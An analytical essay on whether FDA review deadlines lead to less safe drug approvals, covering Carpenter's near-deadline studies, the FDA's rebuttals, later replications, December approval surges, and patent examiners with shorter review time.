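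The FDA's list gives this some support. Eight of the 13 near-deadline drugs with a problem had priority review, compared with four of the 23 others. But only two of the eight were for grave illnesses: Xeloda for cancer and Epivir for HIV. The rest were two painkillers (Vioxx and Celebrex), three diabetes drugs (Rezulin, Avandia and Actos) and Evista, which prevents bone loss. Diabetes is serious, but patients already had other treatments for it, and there is even less reason to accept a dangerous painkiller. Priority status might matter for some other reason, such as a six-month review being too short for a drug that millions of people will take. That would be closer to a deadline effect than to the FDA's explanation.

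The FDA approved all five of the withdrawn drugs listed as "within two months of the deadline" in the last few days before it. It approved Bextra and Baycol on the last day, Raxar, an antibiotic, two days early, and Vioxx and Rezulin three days early. This doesn't by itself show that the deadlines made approvals less safe. If most first-cycle approvals come in the final few days, most of the approvals that turn out badly will too.

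### The correction

Carpenter replied in the same issue of the journal and admitted errors. The most serious was that his team had coded 35 priority drugs, about one drug in nine, as standard. This matters because a drug's track determines its deadline. A priority drug approved at the last minute, in month six, looks like an early approval if it is coded as standard. One approved in month ten, four months late, can look like a last-minute approval. The errors could therefore have pushed the result in either direction.

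He attributed other differences to the stopping dates and to his team's rounding of review times, which could move an approval by up to two weeks. That shift matters because so many approvals fall within days of the goal date. For instance, the FDA approved the antipsychotic Zyprexa eight days after the 12-month mark, so rounding to the nearest month would put its approval on the deadline.

However, he did not accept the FDA's list as correct. In a 151-page memo released with his raw data, he wrote that his team had left out "four or five" boxed warnings but that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised data, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had been withdrawn or received a boxed warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

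Those numbers used roughly the original stopping date. When Carpenter extended the count through 2007, as the FDA had done, the rates rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The corrected analysis through 2007 gave odds ratios between 2.1 and 3.6, below the original 4.4 and 5.5.

By then Carpenter and the FDA agreed on more than their statements suggested. They agreed on how many drugs were in each group. In the comparison group, Carpenter's 9.7% works out to 22 drugs with a problem, and the FDA counted 23. Among drugs approved near the deadline, his 20% is about 18, and the FDA counted 13. The difference of about five was presumably drugs with boxed warnings that Carpenter believed the FDA had overlooked. The raw odds ratio is 2.4 with Carpenter's counts (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.7) and 1.5 with the FDA's, with an interval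 that includes 1.

### How much a few drugs matter

Neither count is robust. The FDA counts six withdrawn drugs as approved away from the deadline, including Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. The agency approved this priority drug in its first review cycle after 7.4 months, six weeks past the original goal date. If the agency extended that date by three months, as the rules allow, Lotronex was approved near its actual deadline. Reclassifying it as a near-deadline approval raises the FDA's odds ratio for withdrawals from 2.2 to 3.2. The P-value falls from the agency's 0.19 to 0.05 on the simple test that reproduces the agency's figure.

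The FDA's boxed-warning figure is also sensitive to how individual drugs are counted. Moving Elidel to the near-deadline group raises the odds ratio from 1.4 to 1.6. Counting the antibiotic Trovan once lowers it to 1.3. Trovan appears twice in the near-deadline group because the tablet and the injection have different active ingredients, but the FDA approved both on the same day and later added warnings to both on the same day. A full recount would also have to move the drugs that never had a problem, so neither 1.6 nor 1.3 is a better estimate than the FDA's own. But when one drug can determine whether a result is significant, a non-significant result is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless.

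Carpenter's corrected result is only a little less fragile. If three of his 18 near-deadline drugs were wrongly counted as problem drugs in that group, the interval around the raw odds ratio would include 1 once they were removed.

The FDA never disputed that approvals cluster before the goal date, and Throckmorton thought the clustering was even stronger than the study had found. The direction of the safety difference is also fairly certain, because drugs approved near the deadline did worse in every version of the count, including the agency's. But these versions cover largely the same drugs, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among several separate studies. The size of the difference is far less certain. The original ratios of about four to six were too high, and a ratio between 1.5 and 2.5 for either problem is a more reasonable reading of the raw counts.

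Even a reliable ratio of two would not establish why drugs approved near the deadline had more safety problems. The corrections changed the records of which drugs had problems and when the FDA had approved them, but the data still included no measure of how contested each application was. The comparison between drugs approved just before the deadline and those approved after it was the most useful for separating the effect of haste from differences among the drugs, but it relied heavily on incorrectly coded data.

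The authors' policy advice was milder than the headlines. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that they were not arguing for an end to deadlines, and in KFF Health News he suggested that Congress rely less on them and more on hiring staff. That would make sense if the deadlines caused the difference in safety, but extra reviewers would do little if the difference came only from sorting.

The dispute continued when Carpenter and colleagues published a larger study in 2012. Two of the three FDA letter writers responded with a new co-author. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli again reported data errors and missing confounders, which are other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. Using their own cleaned data, they found no robust or significant link between time constraints and later safety events. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events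 Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that a separate team had also linked near-deadline approval to more safety events.

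## Later studies of near-deadline approval and of faster review

The 2008 dispute depended on a handful of drugs. Two later studies repeated the test with more drugs and a longer follow-up, and both found more safety problems among near-deadline approvals. Other researchers have asked whether faster review in general makes drugs less safe, with mixed but often reassuring results. These results conflict less with the near-deadline findings than they seem to, because a review can be fast without ending at its deadline.

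### The 2012 study

Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 study covered 337 new molecular entities submitted from 1993 to 2006. The 2008 study covered 313 submitted from 1993 to 2004, so most of the drugs are the same. The later study is closer to a reanalysis with more outcomes and a longer follow-up than to an independent replication.

They first measured how deadlines had changed the timing of approvals. They estimated approval rates for 484 priority drugs in each month of review, adjusting for the number of FDA staff and the company that applied.

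| Month of review | Ratio for drugs submitted after the 1992 law | Ratio for drugs submitted before it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.12 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 17.48 | 0.057 |
| 7 | 11.11 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 9.72 | 0.10 |

In every row, one ratio is the reciprocal of the other (1 divided by 17.48 is 0.057, for example), so the two columns appear to be a single comparison written in two ways. On that reading, a priority drug still under review in month six was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as a similar drug before the law, and a drug in month four was about twice as likely. Carpenter and colleagues instead read each column as the course of a typical review, which is how they arrived at an eightfold rise in the approval rate between months four and six.

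The eightfold figure then measures how much more the law changed approvals in month six than in month four, not how the chance of approval rises during a review. The main conclusion still holds, because the law clearly moved approvals toward the goal date, but the low ratio for month six before the law is not additional evidence for it.

The researchers then compared the safety records of drugs approved in the two months before the goal date with those of all the other drugs. The intervals in the table are calculated from the researchers' standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

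| Outcome | Drugs | Ratio, near-deadline against others | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 337 | 3.27 (odds) | 1.64 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 337 | 6.92 (odds) | 5.42 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.70 (rate) | 0.36 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 337 | 1.54 (odds) | 0.50 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The result for safety alerts is the most precise of the first three and also the smallest. The result for dosage forms is compatible with no difference, although the 2008 study had reported an odds ratio of 3.3. Carpenter and colleagues found a difference in dosage forms among standard drugs alone, but they had no reason to expect a difference for standard drugs and not for priority drugs.

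The ratio for withdrawals, 6.92, is surprisingly high. It exceeds even the original study's 5.5, although the corrections in between had lowered the estimates. A few drugs could account for that, and the method may also have raised the ratio. The model gives each of 137 diseases its own underlying level of risk, so the ratio compares drugs for the same disease. Such ratios are usually further from 1 than those from raw counts, so 6.92 is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

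The model also controlled for priority review, which FDA economists had suggested in 2008 as an explanation for the gap. Priority status had no clear link with later boxed warnings or withdrawals once the model included the other factors, and the near-deadline difference remained. Novelty did not explain the difference either. New drugs were more likely to receive a boxed warning if many drugs for the same disease were already on sale. This is the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar drugs were riskier, but it fits the FDA's decision to put warnings on whole classes of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

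### Matching and advisory committees

A regression can mislead if the two groups of drugs are very different, so Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with other drugs that had similar recorded characteristics. One method, optimal matching, chooses the set of matches with the smallest overall differences and keeps most of the drugs. The other, coarsened exact matching, sorts drugs into broad categories and discards any that have no counterpart in the same category.

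They report that the estimates varied somewhat with the method, but no check produced a significant result in the opposite direction. One matched analysis compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after reviews of similar length before 1992, when there was no deadline, and it supported the main result. This comparison is in principle one of the best ways to separate a deadline effect from a selection effect, but reviews were so slow before the law that a drug approved in six or even 12 months was exceptional and probably had an unusually strong application. Matching also can't balance unrecorded factors, such as how much the reviewers had argued over a drug.

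Carpenter and colleagues suspect that if haste causes the extra problems, it does so late in the review, when the FDA settles the label and consults outside experts. Among drugs approved from 1986 to 2006, those with a deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee than those without one. Near-deadline approvals also had fewer committee reviews than other approvals, but the difference was significant in only one of two models.

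Skipping a committee meeting may matter because members usually discuss the drug's label. They did so at all 26 meetings on new drugs from 2008 that Carpenter and colleagues examined, and the discussion was cursory at only two. But the FDA tends to consult committees about difficult applications, so fewer meetings could also mean that the near-deadline drugs looked simpler, which would count against the selection explanation.

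All of these comparisons leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, on which it doesn't consistently publish data. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the deadline also led to more refusals.

The FDA's economists also disputed the 2012 results, so a test by people outside the dispute was more useful than another exchange between the same two sides.

### A separate team's test

Nicholas Downing, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and colleagues published such a test in *JAMA* in 2017. According to Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017), they followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events affecting 71 of the products: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

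Modest (2017), in *Postmarketing adverse effects of drugs*, reports that 52 of the products won approval within 60 days of the deadline. After adjustment for characteristics such as drug type and the disease treated, their rate of safety events was 1.90 times that of the other products (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Because there were only three withdrawals, the result almost entirely reflects warnings and communications, which range from minor to grave. It provides very little evidence about whether near-deadline drugs are more likely to leave the market.

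Downing's sample overlaps only partly with those of the earlier studies. The 2008 study covered approvals through 2005, so if approvals were spread evenly over the decade, it missed about half of Downing's products. The 2012 study covered approvals through 2007, which leaves about three years of approvals that neither study covered. Even for the shared drugs, Downing and colleagues counted events until February 2017 and did their own coding. Their ratio of 1.90 is close to the 1.70 for safety alerts in the 2012 study and well below that study's odds ratios for boxed warnings and withdrawals. The studies' agreement on direction is better evidence now than it was in 2008, and the more precise estimates suggest somewhat less than a doubling of the event rate.

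Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of safety events (0.24 to 0.87). They suggest in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, which lets the FDA approve them sooner. This is the kind of sorting that the selection explanation describes, but among the fastest reviews.

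The two findings overlap for priority drugs. Their six-month goal falls at about 183 days, so a priority drug approved just before its deadline is both a near-deadline approval and a review of under 200 days. In a model of this type the ratios multiply, and 1.90 times 0.46 is 0.87, so the estimated event rate for such a drug is no higher than for one that had a longer review and no deadline close by. For a standard drug approved around day 300, just before its ten-month deadline, only the 1.90 ratio applies.

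The evidence in the 2008 dispute pointed the other way, since most of the near-deadline drugs on the FDA's list of problem drugs had priority review. The calculation assumes that a deadline matters equally in short and long reviews, and Downing and colleagues may not have had enough drugs to test this. But the calculation shows that their results don't support a simple rule that the shortest reviews are the most dangerous. They advised caution in interpreting the findings and called for more research on both speed and deadlines.

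### Tests since 2017, and in other countries

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) at the FDA looked for factors in review records that might predict later safety problems. Drugs with priority review, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have serious safety events later. Most other easily quantified information had no such link. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, they attributed the link with priority review to the greater risk that is acceptable in drugs for serious conditions, much as the FDA's economists had in 2008.

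Schick and colleagues conclude that reviewers may not be able to avoid these later events with the data they have. If so, more time with the same data would not help much, and a deadline would do little harm. But their finding is also a problem for the selection explanation. If an application's recorded features barely predict later problems, sorting by those features can't produce a large difference between near-deadline drugs and the rest. The sorting would have to depend on something harder to quantify, such as reviewers' unease.

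The link between priority review and safety problems may be partly indirect. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* examined drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018. In a simple comparison, drugs given priority review had more serious safety events. In the adjusted analysis, long-term use and a boxed warning at approval were the main factors associated with these events.

More recent work has tended to examine the length or type of review rather than the goal date. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) followed 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019. Among 260 of the later products, the time from approval to the first safety action was about 84% shorter for those with reviews of more than 400 days, though the interval is very wide (time ratio 0.16, 0.03 to 0.73). Like Downing's result for short reviews, this suggests that a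 long review is often a sign of a difficult drug.

Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts earlier signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, before a company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, and the study had no comparison group. Accelerated approval changes how much evidence reviewers receive rather than how long they have to read it, so these findings don't show the effect of a shorter review.

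Researchers do not appear to have run the near-deadline test on European or Canadian approvals. The test would be possible, since European regulators also work to a target, which is 210 days. The Cato Institute describes a study of several countries, including those of the EU, but it looks at approvals before year-ends and holidays rather than before formal deadlines.

Some evidence on review speed comes from Canada, which introduced fees from drug companies in 1994. In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) counted safety withdrawals among 528 drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009. Between 3.9% and 4.4% of the drugs approved in each five-year period were withdrawn. But that was only five to seven drugs per period, and because the count stopped in October 2013, the drugs approved last had the least time to be withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came about three and a half years or more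 after approval.

Lexchin suggests that Canadian reviews may have become less strict. Reports of side effects rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only doubled, which may mean that monitoring had improved. If better monitoring caught more of the dangerous drugs and the share of drugs withdrawn stayed level, fewer dangerous drugs could equally have been approved.

A comparison of American and European cancer drug approvals from 2010 to 2019 is even less informative about safety. According to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*, the FDA reviewed new drugs in half the time its European counterpart took, and three FDA-approved drugs later left the market, compared with one in Europe. The difference is only two drugs, and nearly all the drugs had gone on sale in the United States first.

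### Before and after the user-fee law

If deadlines made approvals less safe, one might expect drugs approved after the 1992 law to have more safety problems than those approved before it. In *Industry funding of the FDA*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) found that the law had substantially shortened approval times, but that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed significantly. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, had already examined withdrawals since the law. *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003), an article in the drug-industry newsletter the Pink Sheet, mentions the FDA's reply that there had been no "real" increase.

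Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) report in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that companies withdrew about 2 to 3% of drugs from both periods, and about equally soon after approval (P = 0.39). They acknowledge that the test had little power to find a difference because withdrawals are so rare. A few drugs could also fall in either period, since the law passed in late 1992 but took effect in practice only during 1993.

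Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, instead used boxed warnings, which are more common. They also found no significant difference between drugs approved before and after the law, among new molecular entities submitted from 1981 to early 2006. Their team included Clark Nardinelli, who later led the FDA's reply to the 2008 study.

They also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to have a boxed warning. This matters for the near-deadline studies too. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will be found sooner in a drug that millions take. If the FDA tries especially hard to meet the goal date for drugs that will sell well, those drugs will show more problems even if their reviews were just as good. The 2008 study included the number of people hospitalized for each disease, which is only a rough guide to a drug's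 sales, and the main 2012 model did not include sales.

Other comparisons were less reassuring. Frank and colleagues (2014) found more new boxed warnings and withdrawals among drugs approved after the law than among those approved before it. Two 2008 economic studies of reported serious side effects reached different results. Olson linked faster reviews to more reports, while Grabowski and Wang found no such link after accounting for other characteristics of the drugs. Side effect reports far outnumber withdrawals, which makes small differences easier to detect, but the number of reports also depends heavily on how many people take a drug and how readily doctors report problems. Monitoring and the FDA's readiness to issue warnings also changed over the same years as the speed of review, which weakens comparisons across decades.

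None of the null results is strong evidence against a deadline effect. Suppose companies withdraw 2.5% of drugs for safety reasons when there is no deadline, and approval near a deadline doubles the risk to 5%. By the FDA's count, only 28% of approvals in the 2008 data were near the deadline, so the overall withdrawal rate would rise from 2.5% to 3.2%. With 350 drugs approved before the law and 300 after it, a standard test would detect that increase less than one time in ten. Even if the risk had doubled for every drug approved after the law, the test would miss it about three times in five.

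So the findings of no significant change after 1992 and of twice the risk near the deadline can both be true. The before-and-after studies rule out a general collapse in safety, but they provide little evidence about a problem confined to a quarter of approvals, especially since the same law also gave the FDA money for more reviewers.

### More staff or tighter deadlines

Extra staff may account for much of the faster review. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of staff funding mattered much more than whether taxpayers or companies provided it. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), the researchers estimated that the average approval time would have remained around 24 months if staffing had stayed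 at its 1980 level. Carpenter said that the effect of hiring was visible several years before PDUFA passed, and that a search for other effects of the law had found little.

The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 additional staff can't hold across the agency's whole expansion. Staff at the FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which at that rate would have shortened reviews by almost 45 months. But reviews had averaged less than 34 months for drugs approved from 1979 to 1986. Each new group of reviewers presumably made less difference than the one before.

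In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to the law, mostly in its first five years. This appears to be the opposite conclusion, but the law's fees paid for much of the hiring. In the version of this analysis that Philipson and colleagues use, approval times depend on the year, the type of drug and whether the law was in force, but not on the number of staff. The law's estimated effect in such a model therefore includes the effect of the staff its fees paid for as well as that of its deadlines.

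The 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found that the law had sharply changed when approvals happen. This is compatible with the staffing result if more staff shortened the average review while the deadline concentrated approvals just before a particular date. Staffing and the deadline would then both speed up review, but with different implications for safety. More reviewers give the agency more hours of work per month, so it can finish sooner without checking less, whereas a deadline adds no hours. However, the 2003 study measured only speed, and nobody has yet shown whether adding reviewers while keeping the same deadline makes near-deadline approvals safer.

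### What earlier access was worth

Even if the deadlines allowed some dangerous drugs through, earlier approval helped patients who would otherwise have waited. Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster approval saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Two of the colleagues were from the biotechnology and investment industries, and Philipson had spent part of the period as an economic adviser to the head of the FDA.

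Philipson and colleagues derived the first figure from the economic value of faster approval, not by counting lives saved. They estimated how long each drug would have taken to win approval without the law, and how much more its sales over its life on the market were worth because they started sooner. From sales they estimated the companies' profits and the consumers' surplus, which is what a drug is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. For 284 drugs the total gain was $18 billion to $31 billion in 1992 dollars, depending on how much of the drugs' value the companies captured in their prices. They then converted this gain to years of life by valuing each year at $100,000.

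The losses come from nine drugs, including Vioxx, Rezulin and Baycol, that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew. The FDA's database of side effects held reports of 3,252 deaths among people taking them. Philipson and colleagues calculated how long each person would normally have lived and arrived at a total of 55,601 lost years, 21,815 of them from Vioxx.

They call this an extreme upper bound, and in some ways it is, because they assume that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine drugs without the law, that the drugs helped nobody, and that everyone who died would otherwise have had a normal lifespan. But it is an upper bound only on the law's responsibility for reported deaths, not on all the harm the drugs did. Doctors don't report most side effects, and the bound also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalizations that did not end in death and all the harm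 from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning.

The choice of $100,000 also matters, because a higher value makes each lost year count for more without changing the estimated gain in dollars. Philipson and colleagues use a range up to $300,000 elsewhere in the paper. The table uses their figures with a 3% discount rate, which gives less weight to later gains and losses.

| In billions of 1992 dollars | A life-year worth $100,000 | A life-year worth $300,000 |
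|---|---|---|
| Loss from the nine withdrawn drugs | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| Gain to consumers and companies | 18 to 31 | 18 to 31 |
| Gain to consumers alone | 7 to 19 | 7 to 19 |

The total gain exceeds the loss at either value. But about $11 billion of the gain is company profit, which patients might not accept as compensation for unsafe drugs. At $300,000 per year of life, the loss is larger than the lowest estimate of consumers' gain.

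Underreporting could also reverse the result. With a year of life valued at $100,000, the losses would exceed the total gain if the true number of deaths were four to seven times the number reported. On the other hand, the gains include only sales in the United States, and some of the reported deaths would have happened without the drugs.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues used reports to the FDA to estimate that each safety withdrawal goes with about 29,700 additional reports of side effects associated with a death. The nine drugs that Philipson and colleagues studied had an average of about 360 reported deaths each, roughly one-eightieth as many. Underreporting can't explain the gap, because both figures come from reports. The higher figure is a statistical association that Carpenter and colleagues describe as no more than suggestive, so the count of reported deaths for particular drugs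 is the safer starting point.

This estimate is hard to apply to deadlines, mainly because it measures the value of the whole law, including the hiring. If extra staff produced most of the speed, patients would keep most of the gain under a looser deadline. The relevant comparison would then be between the harm that a few more weeks of review could prevent and the benefit that patients would lose by waiting. Philipson and colleagues did not make that comparison.

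## Studies in which the calendar or the workload sets the time

A difficult drug may still be under review at its goal date for reasons unrelated to haste. The dates of public holidays don't depend on how dangerous the drugs under review are, and a staffing rule can cut an official's hours per case regardless of what is in the files. If decisions get worse just before a holiday or just after such a cut, riskier products are a less likely explanation, though still a possible one if officials can choose which cases to finish before the holiday.

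### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looks for informal deadlines in drug regulation. It covers 3,312 FDA approvals between January 1980 and September 2016, and 4,871 approvals up to June 2014 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals came evenly through the year, about 8.5% would fall in December. The actual share was 15.07% in the United States, 21.06% in the other countries and 18.64% overall.

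Approvals also cluster at the end of the month. In the United States, 45.5% more came after the 20th than in either of the month's first two ten-day periods, and the figure for the other countries was 50.5%. The extra day that the last period often has accounts for only about four percentage points of the gap. The FDA approves more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in an ordinary week, while regulators elsewhere do not. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals rise in the week before Lunar New Year, though this increase is marginally significant.

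No official target would produce this pattern. The FDA counts each goal date from the day the application arrives, and it reports yearly approvals for a fiscal year that ends in September, so an annual quota would cause a rush in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a break. The evidence is clearer for the United States than for other countries, where the approval date is the first date on which a commercial database lists the drug as registered or launched. Companies, not regulators, decide when to launch.

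Their model treats the days before a holiday as a time when delay is unusually costly. A regulator gains R by approving a drug and loses C if the drug proves unsafe. Waiting costs d and reveals for certain whether the drug is safe. The regulator approves a drug at once only if its estimated chance of being safe is above

1 − d / (C − R)

and refuses it at once if the chance is below d/R. Suppose R is 5, C is 15 and d is 1. The regulator then approves a drug immediately if it is at least 90% sure of its safety, refuses it if it is less than 20% sure, and investigates everything in between. If the cost of delay doubles before Christmas, the two thresholds move to 80% and 40%. More unsafe drugs get through, but the regulator also refuses more drugs without a proper look.

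Like Carpenter and colleagues, they expect haste to make approval more likely, because the harm from a bad drug appears much later. They could not test this because they had no dates for refusals.

### Reports of harm

Cohen and colleagues measured safety by counting the reports of adverse effects that manufacturers, doctors and patients send to regulators. The American reports run from 2004 to 2016, and each counts only against the drug it names as the main suspect. The main estimates compare drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The table shows these estimates as percentages, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

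| Time of approval | Extra reports, United States (95% interval) | Extra reports, European Union (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% (0 to 51%) | 18% (6 to 32%) |
| After the 20th of any month | 24% (8 to 42%) | 8% (0 to 17%) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% (38 to 331%) | −27% (−48 to 2%) |

The American estimate for December is barely significant at conventional levels, if at all, and the real uncertainty is probably greater than reported. A drug appears in the data once for every disease it treats, so the 9,389 American entries come from at most 3,312 drugs. The standard errors account for similarities among drugs for the same disease, but not for repeated entries of the same drug.

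The Thanksgiving excess fits the theory in one respect, since it appears only in the country that celebrates the holiday. But a few hurried days are unlikely to more than double the harm a drug does. Judging by the usual number of approvals per week, the estimate rests on roughly 90 drugs, so a few drugs with very many reports could have produced it.

The size of the December effect also depends on the statistical method. The figures in the table come from a regression on the logarithm of the number of reports, which limits the influence of drugs with very many reports. In a Poisson regression, which gives those drugs more weight, American drugs approved in December had about twice as many reports as those approved in other months. European drugs approved in December had 16% more, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

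Cohen and colleagues also say that the most rushed drugs did worst, but they judged the rush by December's share of the year's approvals, as a stand-in for how busy the month was, rather than by how long each drug's review took. When that share was nine percentage points higher, December drugs had roughly 10% more reports relative to other drugs, in both the United States and Europe. This result is consistent with reviewers being overworked. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it is equally consistent with regulators who have few approvals that year lowering their standards to raise the total.

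### Popular drugs, publicity and timed submissions

Widely used drugs attract more reports, so Cohen and colleagues adjusted the American figures for the number of prescriptions in a national survey. They also adjusted for priority review and the number of generic drugs the FDA approved in the same month. After these adjustments, the December excess rose to 41%, and reports of deaths were 24% higher. The survey did not cover every drug, and none of the adjustments accounts for publicity. A drug in the news or in the courts attracts more reports than a less publicized drug with the same side effects.

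Differences in time on the market would weaken the finding. A drug approved in December has been on sale for up to 11 months less than one approved the previous January, so it should have slightly fewer reports.

Lunar New Year is not a deadline for American reviewers, so drugs that the FDA approved in the week before it should have shown no difference. The total number of reports for these drugs was not significantly higher, but they had 67% more reports of deaths and 66% more reports of serious effects, and both differences were significant. Desk-clearing can't explain this, so something else, perhaps chance in a small group of drugs, can evidently produce differences larger than the December one.

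Companies might also time their submissions so that decisions fall in December, when reviewers are distracted. Cohen and colleagues found submission dates for 1,890 American applications and calculated each decision's due date, assuming ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. The due dates did not cluster in December, and drugs due in December had 12% fewer reports than others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the interval runs from 41% fewer to 31% more, so the test could easily have missed an excess of 20%. Some of the due dates are also wrong, because the FDA changed its review goals and the start of its clock over the period.

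The drugs approved in December were not noticeably more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target. This makes it less likely that reviewers save the hard cases for the end of the year, although reviewers can also have doubts about drugs that are not novel. The published controls do not include how close each drug was to its goal date, so some of the December approvals may also have been near-deadline approvals.

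### A cap or a second look

Cohen and colleagues estimate that December rushes cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. Regulators there approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved at other times have about 1,200 adverse-event reports each. If December approvals have 20% more, that adds about 18,500 reports. In the United States, 7.6% of reports involve a death, and applying that share to the extra reports gives about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions give up to 9,000. These figures are very rough, because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the death. They also leave out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

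If regulators are too cautious in general, some loosening could do more good than harm, but Cohen and colleagues point out that there would be no reason to loosen the standard only in December. They suggest two remedies.

The first option is to smooth approvals over the year, for example by capping a regulator's approvals in any month at twice its average for the previous 11 months. At the FDA, December's share is 1.95 times the average of the other months, so this cap would take effect only in unusually busy years. In the other countries, where the ratio is 2.9, it would hold back about a third of December's approvals. A cap could also make things worse if reviewers competed for the last places under it.

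The second remedy is a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would go through one more evaluation before going on sale, in early January for instance. This targets the suspect decisions more directly than a longer review for every drug, and a few weeks' delay harms patients less. It would work only if a second evaluation could reveal problems missed in the first. Reviewers might also take less care in December if they knew somebody would check again.

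### Patent examiners with half the hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, so researchers can see what happens when the time shrinks. The allowance depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10 to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a grade 7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a grade 14 examiner gets 23.4. For simple tools, examiners at those grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

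Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion shouldn't bring an examiner easier or better ones. Frakes and Wasserman also compared each examiner's decisions across grades, which removes any lasting difference between lenient and strict examiners.

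Examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Between grades 7 and 14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after adjustment for years of experience. Growing experience doesn't explain the rise well, because the rate jumped at each of the later promotions and eventually drifted down between promotions. Promoted examiners also cited less earlier work from their own searches, and a smaller share of their objections were for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to draw on several earlier inventions.

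The last two promotions also give examiners more authority to sign off their own decisions, so Frakes and Wasserman considered whether lighter supervision had made examiners careless. But the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Supervisors may still have relaxed informally, but they would have had to do so at each promotion and then become stricter again over the following years, which seems unlikely.

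A higher grant rate does not by itself show error. To judge whether the extra patents were valid, Frakes and Wasserman used the 172,103 patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by an examiner at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those granted at grade 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 11). That difference is about 16% of the average approval rate, which was 44%.

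A simple calculation suggests that the extra patents were weak. If a grade 7 examiner grants 60 of 100 applications and both foreign offices approve 47% of those, about 28 succeed abroad. If the same examiner grants 70 at grade 14 and both foreign offices approve 40% of those, the number is again 28, so almost none of the ten extra patents would have succeeded abroad. The true share could well be higher, because the seven-point gap is uncertain and inventions that companies try to patent on three continents are not typical.

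Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as those at grade 7. They later estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million on applications and lawsuits, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work.

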